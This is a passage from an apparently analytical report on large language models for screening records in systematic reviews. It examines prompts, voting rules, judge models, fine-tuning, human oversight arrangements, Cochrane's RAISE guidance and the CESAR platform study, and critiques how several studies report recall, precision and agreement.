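Smaller and slightly older models show the same trade-off. In *Accuracy of Cloud-Based Large Language Models to Screen Abstracts*, a 2026 conference abstract, GPT-5 nano scored each abstract five times, from 1 ("definite exclude") to 5 ("definite include"). Keeping every abstract with an average score above 1 gave a recall of 90% to 98% across five reviews, but precision or specificity was only 15% in one of them. Ranking papers instead of excluding them doesn't remove the risk. Garrison (2026) reports that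 GPT-5 ranked some studies from Cochrane reviews low, and concludes that people still need to review every abstract.

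## Reducing errors with prompts, voting and second models

Many proposed remedies for screening errors reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so it helps to look at both counts and not only a combined score.

### Fuller prompts

Zabaleta and Lin tested three prompts for screening titles and abstracts on 22 open-weight models. The basic prompt contains only the question of whether a paper uses AI to automate any part of a scientific review. The second adds a definition of what counts, with examples such as deduplication and data extraction. The third also lists kinds of paper to exclude, including ordinary literature reviews about AI in some field. The table shows the average F2 score, which favours recall over precision.

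| Prompt | All 22 models | Nine Llama models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| With inclusion criteria | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| With inclusion and exclusion criteria | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Adding the inclusion criteria to the prompt raised the average by 17.0%, and adding the exclusion criteria brought the total gain to 28.8%. Zabaleta and Lin describe the third prompt as requiring "explicit exclusion reasoning", but it just lists the exclusion criteria and asks for only a yes or no.

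They also write that the pattern holds across model families, but their scores don't support this. The Llama models account for about 92% of the gain. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.25 to 0.79, while Qwen3 30B fell from 0.71 to 0.57. The seven models that scored above 0.6 with the basic question fell on average from 0.68 to 0.65 with the fullest prompt. Few review teams would use the baseline prompt, since it leaves out the criteria. The 28.8% gain therefore measures the benefit of stating criteria at all, and is little help in deciding how to word them.

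Worked examples gave mixed results. Zabaleta and Lin report that examples did not help overall, but in their published table, average F2 with the fullest prompt rises from 0.48 without examples to 0.51 with two and 0.52 with five. They tried several mixes of eligible and ineligible examples, and the table may show only the better mixes.

For full texts, they added a rationale to each example: a quotation from the paper and a researcher's one-sentence explanation of the decision. Average F2 rose from 0.551 to 0.633, or 15%. Prompts without any examples averaged 0.681, so by these figures a team would do better without examples. The table again has higher averages, about 0.68 for examples without rationales and 0.77 for examples with them. Adding rationales helps by a similar amount in both sets of figures, but it is unclear whether examples with rationales work better than no examples.

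All these full-text scores are worse than they look. Of the 200 papers labelled for this stage, 172 were eligible, so accepting every paper would give an F2 of about 0.97. A much lower score mostly means that a model rejected eligible papers or gave no usable answer. The rationales evidently reduced those failures, but the test included too few ineligible papers to show whether they also helped models recognise ineligible ones.

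A prompt can also push a model towards inclusion. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) tried this on a review of early warning symptoms before psychosis that screened 7,741 abstracts and included 71 studies. They reorganised the criteria by PICOS element and reworded them to favour inclusion.

| Model | Studies found, of 71 | False positives | Extra false positives per extra study |
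|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 31, then 60 | 159, then 1,896 | 60 |
| Gemini Flash | 15, then 39 | 49, then 529 | 20 |

Recall rose sharply for both models, but with very different trade-offs. The test changed both the order and the wording of the criteria, so it is unclear which mattered.

### How much of the paper to include

In the nudge study, switching Llama 3.1 8B to the full text lowered its recall from 72% to 51% and raised its precision from 63% to 72%, perhaps because long papers distract the model. But the comparison is flawed, because the checking prompt that Chauhan and colleagues published has a slot for the full text, so the "short" configuration may have used whole papers in its second step. That would explain why its published reasons include details from beyond the introduction.

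Giving a model too little information about a paper also makes its screening less accurate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026) gave models different parts of the record for 100 papers from two reviews. Adding the title, the keywords or both to the abstract changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Replacing the abstract with the title and keywords lowered accuracy by 5.55 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 9.9). The abstract seems to contain most of what a model can use in a first screen, and reviewers can save the full text for papers that pass it.

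The number of papers in one prompt also affects the results. Figalová and colleagues submitted their 1,131 records either all at once or in smaller files. In both comparisons, submitting them all at once found fewer eligible studies.

### The same paper, screened twice

A language model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero it should always choose the most probable word, so the same paper should always get the same answer. In practice it often doesn't. Hida and colleagues ran 12 models five times at temperature zero, and attribute the remaining variation to rounding and to the way computers process many calculations in parallel. They measured agreement between runs with a coefficient that equals 1 when all the answers match. It ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B. (The models answered on a seven-point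 scale, so some of this variation would not have changed a verdict.)

A model can be consistent and still be inaccurate. Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answers every time, but in one of the two reviews 66.8% of its decisions were right, slightly fewer than the 67.6% it would have got right by excluding every paper.

Two runs can also have nearly the same recall but find different studies. The two nominally identical GPT-5.4 runs by Figalová and colleagues each missed about 17% of the eligible studies, but they disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept. Keeping every record that either run accepted would have raised recall to about 87%. Compared with an average single run, this would have found 14 or 15 more eligible studies and added 47 full texts to read. That is about three full texts for each additional study, which is well worth the extra reading. It would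 still have missed about 40 eligible studies that both runs rejected.

### Why a majority of seven can lose most of the evidence

Self-consistency uses this variation deliberately. The model screens the same paper several times at a higher temperature, and the majority answer wins. If each run accepts a paper with probability p, independently of the others, then a majority of seven accepts it with probability

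P(at least 4 of 7) = Σ C(7, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, for k = 4 to 7

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of seven. For p = 0.3, the four terms are 9.7%, 2.5%, 0.4% and 0.02%, which add up to 12.6%. The table compares the majority rule with two other thresholds.

| Chance that one run accepts | At least 1 of 7 | At least 4 of 7 | All 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.2% | 0.02% | Almost 0 |
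| 30% | 91.8% | 12.6% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 99.98% | 87.4% | 8.2% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 99.7% | 47.8% |

A majority vote across several runs makes a model's usual decision on a paper more likely, whether or not that decision is correct. This reduces occasional errors, such as rejecting an eligible paper that a single run would usually accept, but makes frequent errors more likely. An eligible paper that a single run would usually reject is nearly always lost, and a 70% chance of accepting a review protocol as a trial rises to 87.4%.

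This could explain the worst recall in the nudge study. With seven runs at a temperature of 0.8, Llama 3.1 8B found only 12% of the nudges, almost exactly what the formula gives if each run accepts a nudge 30% of the time. But the same model accepted 72% in a single run at low temperature, so something else must have made each run stricter. The higher temperature or the checking prompt may have contributed. If the first prompt and the check each accepted a nudge with probability 0.55, both would accept it about 30% of the time. Chauhan and colleagues don't report the individual votes, and other patterns would also fit, such as a few nudges that nearly every run accepted and many that hardly any did.

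They recommend this configuration for building "gold-standard" collections because its precision was 100%, but it accepted only about 10 papers. With 10 correct out of 10, the lower end of the 95% interval is 69%, so nearly a third of the papers in a larger collection could be wrongly included. Nudges also made up 44% of the test sample, which is unusually high, and precision would probably be lower in a more ordinary set.

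If every nudge had a 30% chance of getting a vote in each of the seven runs, lowering the threshold to one vote would have found 92% of them. It would also have accepted 30% of the ineligible papers that had only a 5% chance per run. Saving the votes requires no extra runs and lets a team compare thresholds on a labelled sample before choosing one.

### A judge with its own criteria

The check in the nudge study uses a model as judge, in which a second prompt reviews the first verdict. Chauhan and colleagues found it very sensitive to wording and sometimes too conservative. One likely reason is that the two prompts don't contain the same criteria.

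| Requirement | First prompt | Judge prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Works through automatic, subconscious processes | Not listed as a criterion | Required |
| Evidence from an actual implementation or experiment | "Evidence-based", without a definition | Required |
| Financial rewards | None allowed | "Excessive" rewards ruled out in one place, all incentives in another |

A plain report of a reminder letter could therefore pass the first prompt and fail the second, and both verdicts would be correct under the criteria each prompt gave. The judge would not have fixed an error, but the rejection would still count as a false negative if the expert had labelled the letter a nudge. Chauhan and colleagues report that the labels followed the first prompt's criteria, although their general description of a nudge mentions automatic processes.

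They tested no configuration without the judge, but its effect can be estimated. All 197 test papers had already passed the first prompt once. If the same model at low temperature would have accepted them again, the judge made nearly all the rejections in the short-input configuration. In that case, it removed 74 of the 111 false positives and 24 of the 86 nudges, or about three false positives for each nudge lost. If a missed study counts as ten false positives, the judge raised the weighted error from 111 to 277. The judge may still have been worth using for a database that must not contain invented nudges.

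A fairer test would give both prompts the same criteria and score the system with and without the second step. The judge should also state which criterion a paper fails, so that someone can see whether the judge found a mistake or applied a different rule.

### An actor and a critic

In Godhwani and Benrimoh's system, OLIVER, an "actor" model screens each abstract, and a different "critic" model then screens it again, given the actor's verdict and stated confidence. They tried three rules for combining the answers. The table shows the results with GPT-5 mini as the actor and Grok 4 Fast as the critic, scored against the studies in each final review. The smaller review covered social conditions in studies that track mental health through phones and wearable devices.

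| Method | Smaller review: found, of 63 | False positives | Psychosis review: found, of 71 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini alone | 63 | 159 | 57 | 642 |
| Grok 4 Fast alone | 58 | 96 | 31 | 159 |
| Either accepts | 63 | 174 | 39 | 723 |
| Critic can overrule | 62 | 145 | 28 | 640 |
| Both must accept | 62 | 132 | 15 | 350 |

The combined rule that required agreement lost one study in the smaller review and removed 42 false positives. In the psychosis review, it halved the false positives but lost 24 more studies than the "either" rule, which leaves 15 out of 71.

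Comparisons with the single models are unreliable. GPT-5 mini found 57 studies alone. The "either" rule accepts whatever GPT-5 mini accepts, so it should have found at least 57, but it found 39. The critic can't have caused this, because the actor works first, so the runs or the prompts must have differed. The veto rule's results are also puzzling. If the critic could only cancel an inclusion, the rule would be the same as requiring both models to accept, but the two rules' results differ widely. The difference would make sense if the critic's decision were final whether it accepted or rejected a study.

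Godhwani and Benrimoh argue that pairing models mainly makes their stated confidence more trustworthy. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In the psychosis review, the pairs scored between 0.03 and 0.08, far better than the single models. But a program that gave every abstract a probability of zero would score 0.009, because so few were eligible. The single models' scores are hard to believe. Gemini Flash scored 0.69 although 98.6% of its decisions were right, and full confidence in every decision would have scored about 0.014. The calculation may have treated confident exclusions as confident inclusions.

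### Either, both or a vote

Models can also screen independently, without seeing each other's answers. The rule for combining them largely determines which error falls.

| Rule | Missed studies | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Include if any model accepts | Fewer | More |
| Include only if all models accept | More | Fewer |
| Include above a set number of votes | Fewer with a low threshold | Fewer with a high threshold |
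| Decide only when all models agree, and send the rest to a person | Fewer, if the person decides well | Fewer, if the person decides well |
| Let a critic overrule an inclusion | More | Fewer |

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* gives the clearest numbers. It tested every pair of five models on 119,695 records from Cochrane searches. These are the results for one pair, with counts calculated from the published rates.

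| Rule | Eligible papers found, of 271 | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | 205 | About 2,800 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 223 | About 2,100 |
| Either accepts | 241 | About 3,800 |
| Both accept | 187 | About 1,100 |

Gemini missed 66 eligible papers and Claude missed 48. They missed 30 of the same papers, compared with about 12 expected if their errors had been unrelated. They also shared about 1,100 false positives, compared with about 50 expected by chance. No rule based only on these two models' verdicts can remove these shared errors without also undoing correct decisions. The "either" rule still loses every eligible paper that both reject, and the "both" rule still keeps every paper that both wrongly accept.

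Models make some of the same errors partly because they work from the same prompt and abstract. An ambiguous criterion in the prompt can mislead all of them, and the abstract may leave out the fact needed to decide. Some reviews are also harder to screen than others. In a smaller test on the same Cochrane reviews, the ensemble study found that models tended to do worse on the reviews where human screeners also did worse, though the relationship was weak. Wrong reference labels also produce shared errors, because every model that judges the paper correctly is marked wrong.

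Training data may be another cause. In the psychosis review, OLIVER's "either" rule missed 30 of the 55 studies behind paywalls but only 2 of the 16 that were free to read. Godhwani and Benrimoh suggest that the models' training data included more of the open papers. The missed studies also tended to be older, and older abstracts were shorter, so access may not be the reason.

### Where to set the threshold

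Zabaleta and Lin tested votes among models on titles and abstracts. Their "strong" pool held the five configurations with the highest F2, and their "lenient" pool held ten others with high recall. The published rates fit a test set with 47 eligible papers, which gives these counts:

| Rule | Eligible papers found, of 47 | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 strong votes | 43 | 35 |
| At least 9 of 10 lenient votes | 44 | 42 |
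| Best combined rule with about 98% recall | 46 | 66 |
| At least 3 strong or 4 lenient votes | 47 | 124 |

Finding the last paper added 58 false positives, nearly as many as the previous rule produced in total. The first rule had an F2 of 0.808, against 0.786 for the best single model, a modest gain for five times the computing. The five strong configurations that voted weren't very independent either. Three used Qwen3 models, and two of those were the same model with different prompts, so Qwen3 models alone could decide a vote.

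All four results are probably inflated, because Zabaleta and Lin chose the thresholds using the same papers they tested them on. The last rule later missed an estimated 7.5% of the evidence.

Voting did not help with full texts, where no combination of models beat Llama 3.3 70B alone. In a further analysis with randomly chosen groups of models, a rule that accounted for document length reached an average F2 of 0.968. This was well above the best single model in each group, but roughly what accepting every paper would have scored.

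### Deciding only when all models agree

Hilkenmeier and colleagues accept a verdict only if three models from different companies all agree, and leave the other papers to people. They compared this rule with a majority vote on six datasets.

| Dataset | Majority vote: precision, recall | Papers with full agreement | Full agreement: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bannach-Brown | 0.88, 0.96 | 79% | 0.96, 0.97 |
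| Meijboom | 0.46, 1.00 | 57% | 0.64, 1.00 |
| Menon | 0.91, 0.81 | 61% | 1.00, 0.85 |
| Measles | 0.89, 0.84 | 82% | 0.93, 0.88 |
| Their own review, 471 records | 0.78, 0.92 | 85% | 0.92, 0.98 |
| Their own review, 2,499 records | 0.58, 0.93 | 82% | 0.84, 0.99 |

Hilkenmeier and colleagues report that the improvement is statistically significant on every measure. But when three models agree, a majority vote gives the same answer, so the two methods make identical decisions on every paper that the right-hand column covers. The scores rise only because that column leaves out the papers on which the models disagree. The method's real use is to find the papers that most need a human reader.

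Accepting the models' unanimous verdicts without further checks works well when those verdicts are nearly always right. The team revised the prompt 22 times using 471 records from its own review, so the review's other records are a better test. The models agreed on 1,647 of those. Measured against a single reviewer's decisions, they found 186 of the 187 eligible papers and wrongly accepted 40. On the measles and Menon datasets, however, they unanimously rejected 12% and 15%, respectively, of the eligible papers on which they agreed, and nobody would look at those papers again under this method.

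Hida and colleagues recommend a cheaper version, in which one model screens each paper several times and a person decides whenever the answers differ. This catches inconsistent answers but misses any mistake the model makes every time. Llama 3.3 70B's answers never varied, so the method would have sent no papers to a person for review.

More elaborate setups haven't clearly done better. Figalová and colleagues cite work by Akinseloyin and others in which averaging relevance scores from several cheap models worked well, but having models debate or adjudicate brought no consistent benefit.

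### Training a small model for one review

A team can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the team's own screening decisions, instead of rewording the prompt. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, using a model of only 1.2 billion parameters for a review of generative AI in undergraduate computer science teaching. Training on 315 labelled abstracts, 121 of them eligible, took about two minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

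They then ran the model on 8,277 other records, of which 34 were eligible.

| Model | Eligible papers found, of 34 | Ineligible papers accepted, of 8,243 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34 | About 7,737 | 0.44% |
| After fine-tuning | 31 | 1,123 | 2.69% |

The original model accepted almost everything. The fine-tuned model narrowed 8,277 records to 1,154 but missed three eligible papers, for a recall of 91%. Because only 34 papers were eligible, the 95% interval is wide, from about 76% to 98%.

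That is a large improvement for such a small model, but it depended on labels that most teams wouldn't have at the start. Yamoah and colleagues had used 138 eligible papers before the main test, including those in a small test set. That was about 80% of the eligible papers in the review. Only 2% of the records were eligible, so finding that many by reading at random would have meant screening about 6,900 of the roughly 8,650 records. Software that moves likely papers to the front of the queue could shorten the search, but the team would still have found most of its studies before the model was ready. Yamoah and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum number of eligible examples needed is unknown.

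They also report that the model's answers agreed perfectly at three different temperatures. This may be because their method description specifies greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word regardless of temperature. They did not compare the fine-tuned model with a larger model given a good prompt, which is the alternative most review teams would consider.

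## Human checking and the rules for using these tools

Better prompts, voting and training all leave some errors, so a review team also has to decide which of a model's decisions people will check. The main options differ in which records people don't read.

| Arrangement | Errors people can correct | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A person screens everything and the model gives a second decision | Eligible papers that only one of them rejects | Eligible papers that both reject |
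| People read only what the model includes | Invented interventions, review protocols and other false positives | Every eligible paper the model rejects |
| People read papers on which two models disagree | Mistakes that only one model makes | Mistakes that both models make |
| People audit a sample of exclusions | Missed studies in the sample, and repeated mistakes they reveal | Most other missed studies, unless the team screens again |

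None of these recovers a study that a keyword filter removed before screening, as probably happened in the nudge study.

### Who reads what

A model used as a second reviewer saves time only if it replaces a second person. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a model this way in rapid reviews, where one person often screens abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025) describes having the software re-examine only the abstracts that the person excluded. If the person missed 13 of 100 eligible papers and the model recognised 90% of eligible papers, the model would flag about 12 of the 13, provided their errors were unrelated. The real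 gain would probably be smaller, because an abstract that leaves out key information is hard for both. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend this double check particularly for novice reviewers and small teams.

Reading only the model's inclusions saves much more work, but any suitable papers the model rejects are lost. In *Validation of large language models (Llama 3 and ChatGPT-4o mini)*, Llama 3 selected 140 articles and people selected 84, with 62 in common. People checking the model's 140 could have removed any unsuitable papers among the 78 extra ones, but they would have missed 22 of the 84 articles that people selected (26%). Some of those 22 might have been excluded after full-text review, which the study didn't check.

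*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of software that analyses students' evaluations of teaching, screened records with two models that could not see each other's answers. People read the records on which the models disagreed, those marked "possible", and those without an abstract. This arrangement can catch a mistake like Gemini 2.5 Flash's loose reading of "software industry" only if the other model reads the phrase differently. The review warns that agreement between models mainly shows consistency and is not an independent measure of accuracy.

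An audit of a few hundred of the model's exclusions will find few missed studies, so it is mainly useful for estimating how many the model missed overall. It can also reveal a repeated mistake. If two of the missed studies tested decision aids, for example, the team can correct the criteria and screen the rejected papers again. People already check each other's exclusions this way. *A bespoke rapid evidence review process engaging stakeholders* lists shortcuts for rapid reviews, such as having a second person screen the articles that the first person excluded.

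In data extraction, omissions can also go unchecked. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* compared 51,352 extracted data points with human extractions. Median accuracy was 100%, but median completeness was 92%, so a checker who verified only the filled cells would have found few of the errors. Completeness was lower for studies with several subgroups and for findings that were not statistically significant. Leaving out non-significant findings could make a treatment look more effective than it is.

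### When a wrong reason sounds right

Some tools, such as the *TiAb Review Plugin*, show the model's reasons to the people checking its decisions. The software by Huotala and colleagues can show a person recommendations from several models during screening.

This can speed up checking, but a model's reason often repeats the wording of the criteria, so it may convince someone who compares it only with the criteria. For example, Llama's claim that the Utah hospital initiative pre-selected an option sounds like a default nudge, and a checker would have to look for that option in the paper to find the mistake. Highlighting could mislead similarly. In the Panama paper, a model could highlight the recommendation for behavioural nudges but not the sentence about mandatory masks.

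Seeing a model's advice can also make a person's second opinion less independent. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 eligible papers, and a person working alone would recognise 87 of those 100 as eligible. Together they would miss 13. If the person is persuaded by the model's reasons to drop a third of the 87, they would miss 42. The person and the model would also agree more often, which the team could easily mistake for an improvement.

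How often this happens is unclear, because the most relevant experiments used older software and mostly studied risk-of-bias assessment rather than screening. Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, had reviewers judge the risk of bias in four trials with help from the program RobotReviewer, to measure time saved and usability. Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, ran a randomised study of the same program with six reviewers and 26 trials, to see whether a public health institute could adopt it. *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* studied screening by five teams working in parallel, but the software learned from people's decisions and predates today's language models.

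To test directly how a model's advice affects screeners' recall, researchers could give them the same abstracts with no advice, correct advice or deliberately wrong advice. Until there is better evidence, a team can record each screener's decision before showing them the model's.

### What the evidence organisations require

The 2025 position statement by Flemyng and colleagues sets out rules shared by four organisations that publish or support reviews: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They remain responsible for the result and must maintain human oversight. They must also report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, but generally don't have to report help with spelling or grammar.

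The statement supports RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of three guidance papers on good practice, on building and evaluating tools, and on choosing and using them. Before using a tool, reviewers are supposed to examine its purpose, training and test data, measured performance, usability, and terms and documentation. They then decide whether to proceed, proceed with mitigations, or stop. *Right tool, right job* (Flemyng) currently recommends "proceed with mitigations" for all tools based on large language models. Reasons to stop include having no published validation in a relevant context, or having only validation by the tool's developer.

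Cochrane's summary of the March 2026 RAISE guidance has five categories of use.

| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Reviewers may use the output directly if they account for its limitations |
| Human verification required | A person checks the output, typically all of it |
| Requires validation within the review | The team tests the tool in its own review and finds the performance adequate |
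| Exploratory and supplementary use | The output is a starting point or an addition to the usual process |
| Not acceptable for use | Reviewers should not rely on the output |

According to Flemyng and Lenkewitz in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, drafting a protocol with a language model requires human verification, while screening and data extraction require validation within the review. The distinction makes sense because verifying every screening decision would mean reading every record, which would leave the model saving little work. Validation lets a team test the model on some records and rely on it for the rest, so the quality of the test is very important.

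The guidance is less consistent about whether a model may exclude papers that nobody reads. In a training example, Flemyng and Lenkewitz let a tool make the title and abstract decisions if it performs well enough, disagreements are flagged, and every decision can be audited. For Cochrane rapid reviews, Gartlehner and colleagues rule out fully automating any step and require a person to verify all AI outputs. Taken literally, this forbids excluding unread papers in rapid reviews, where speed matters most. Using the model as a second reviewer would satisfy both sets of guidance.

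Government agencies have been more cautious. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* reports that Germany's IQWiG accepts validated classifiers to help screen abstracts, and Britain's NICE recognises AI for classifying study designs and prioritising records. Neither had made formal recommendations on AI-assisted data extraction.

### What authors should report

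Flemyng and colleagues ask authors to name the tool, its version and the dates they used it, and to explain what it did, why using it was justified, how they validated it and what its limitations were. They also want authors to declare any interest in the tool and, where practical, to publish prompts and outputs.

*PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) proposes a more technical checklist with five levels of detail. For off-the-shelf software, review authors would report the product, version and settings. For a system of several cooperating models, they would also report each model's role and include logs of how the models interacted. The levels reflect technical complexity, not risk, so a single prompt that excludes papers without anyone checking its decisions may need more validation than an elaborate system that only polishes text.

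Zabaleta and Lin found that, among papers on automating reviews published since 2023, 38.0% of those about software products reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of those about language models. Some of the software papers may have used a product for another purpose and never intended to test it. Of 118 language model papers with a purely positive verdict, 52% still reported that the system was not reliable enough or did not perform well enough for its intended use.

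### Cochrane's platform study

Cochrane is testing AI tools inside its own reviews in a study called CESAR, described in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026). The design comes from platform trials in medicine, which compare several treatments with one control group and can add or drop treatments while the trial runs. In CESAR, the control is the conventional process, in which two trained researchers complete each step independently.

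*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, an April 2026 presentation by Gartlehner, describes a study that covers 10 to 15 review updates and assigns tools to them by block randomisation to keep the numbers balanced. The study compares conventional, partly automated and fully automated versions of abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. The researchers run the fully automated tasks ten times within a day to see how much recall varies. They also record the time people spend and trace how errors affect each review's statistical results and certainty ratings. Tracing these effects is valuable because recall alone can't show whether a missed study changes a review's conclusion.

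Cochrane selected two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, using information the developers supplied. RTI International, with which Gartlehner is affiliated, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. Gartlehner discloses this and reports no personal ties to either tool.

The study drops a tool that crosses either limit in any row of this table. Flemyng and Gartlehner give different limits for data extraction, so the table shows both.

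| Measure | Stop if the estimate is | Stop if the upper end of the 95% interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening recall | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Full-text specificity | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Extraction sensitivity, Flemyng | Below 92% | Below 97% |
| Extraction sensitivity, Gartlehner | Below 90% | Below 98% |
| Major extraction errors, Flemyng | Above 3% | Above 2% |
| Major extraction errors, Gartlehner | Above 3% | Above 2.5% |

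A tool can also fail on a standard usability questionnaire. The lower and higher limits for screening recall are the 25th and 75th percentiles of answers to a survey about what people expect of AI, so they reflect expectations rather than evidence about how many missed studies are acceptable in a review.

Meeting these rules doesn't show that a tool is good enough. Use of a tool that found 18 of 20 eligible papers, a measured recall of 90%, would continue because the upper end of its interval is about 99%, although its true recall could be as low as 68%. Use of a tool that found 450 of 500, also 90%, would stop because the upper end of its interval is about 92.5%. To show that a tool reaches 95% recall, the lower end of the interval would have to be above 95%.

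The rule for major errors has a different problem, because the upper end of the interval is the most optimistic value for recall but the most pessimistic for errors. Read literally, the rule would drop a tool that made no major errors in 100 items, since the upper end would be 3.6%. The researchers presumably mean the lower end.

Some tools may fail because they accept too many papers. At full text, the systems in *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* had a sensitivity of at least 99% but a specificity of only 6 to 22%, because their developers had favoured sensitivity. *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* reports a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 47.4% for a tool based on GPT-4. All these specificities would fall below the 50% boundary. Abstract screening has no such boundary, so a tool that accepted every abstract would pass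 on accuracy without saving any reading.

Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026. In September, Cochrane (2026) still expected findings later that year, but no interim or final results appear to have been published by early December.

### A 98% agreement rule

The platform study sets limits on recall, but some teams validate their models by overall agreement with people. *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response* (Christen, Shehada and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned scoping review whose preliminary search found 38,137 records. Two people will label random batches of 300 abstracts, and the team will revise the prompt until the model agrees with them on at least 98% of abstracts.

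If 2% of records are eligible, a batch contains about six eligible papers. If agreement means the share of identical decisions, three hypothetical models would score as follows.

| Decisions on 300 abstracts, 6 of them eligible | Recall | Agreement | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 98.0% | Yes |
| Finds 3 and makes no false positives | 50% | 99.0% | Yes |
| Finds all 6 and makes 7 false positives | 100% | 97.7% | No |

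Under this rule, a model that misses half the eligible papers would pass, while one that finds them all but flags seven extra papers to read would fail. Christen and colleagues don't state what share of records they expect to be eligible, but 2% is realistic, since the breast cancer review described earlier kept about that share after reading titles and abstracts. If 5% were eligible, a model that rejected everything would fail with 95% agreement, but one that found 9 of the 15 eligible papers with no false positives would still reach 98%.

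As further safeguards, people will read every paper the model includes or marks as uncertain, and every paper on which two models, from DeepSeek and OpenAI, disagree. If one model were far too strict, people could still see eligible papers that the other didn't reject. But nobody would read the records that both models confidently reject, although the protocol's summary promises "human verification of all decisions".

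Comparing the model with typical human error rates wouldn't fix the rule. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, the source of the earlier 10.8% estimate, suggests that similar error rates may be adequate for software. The model that rejects everything would easily meet that standard, because its error rate is 2%.

A better rule would be to set a minimum recall and test the model against it on enough eligible papers. To be reasonably confident that recall is at least 95%, a team would need the model to find every one of about 60 eligible papers. If 2% of abstracts are eligible, the team would have to label about 3,000 new ones, or ten batches of 300, after the last change to the prompt. That is a lot of reading, but only 8% of the 38,137 records.
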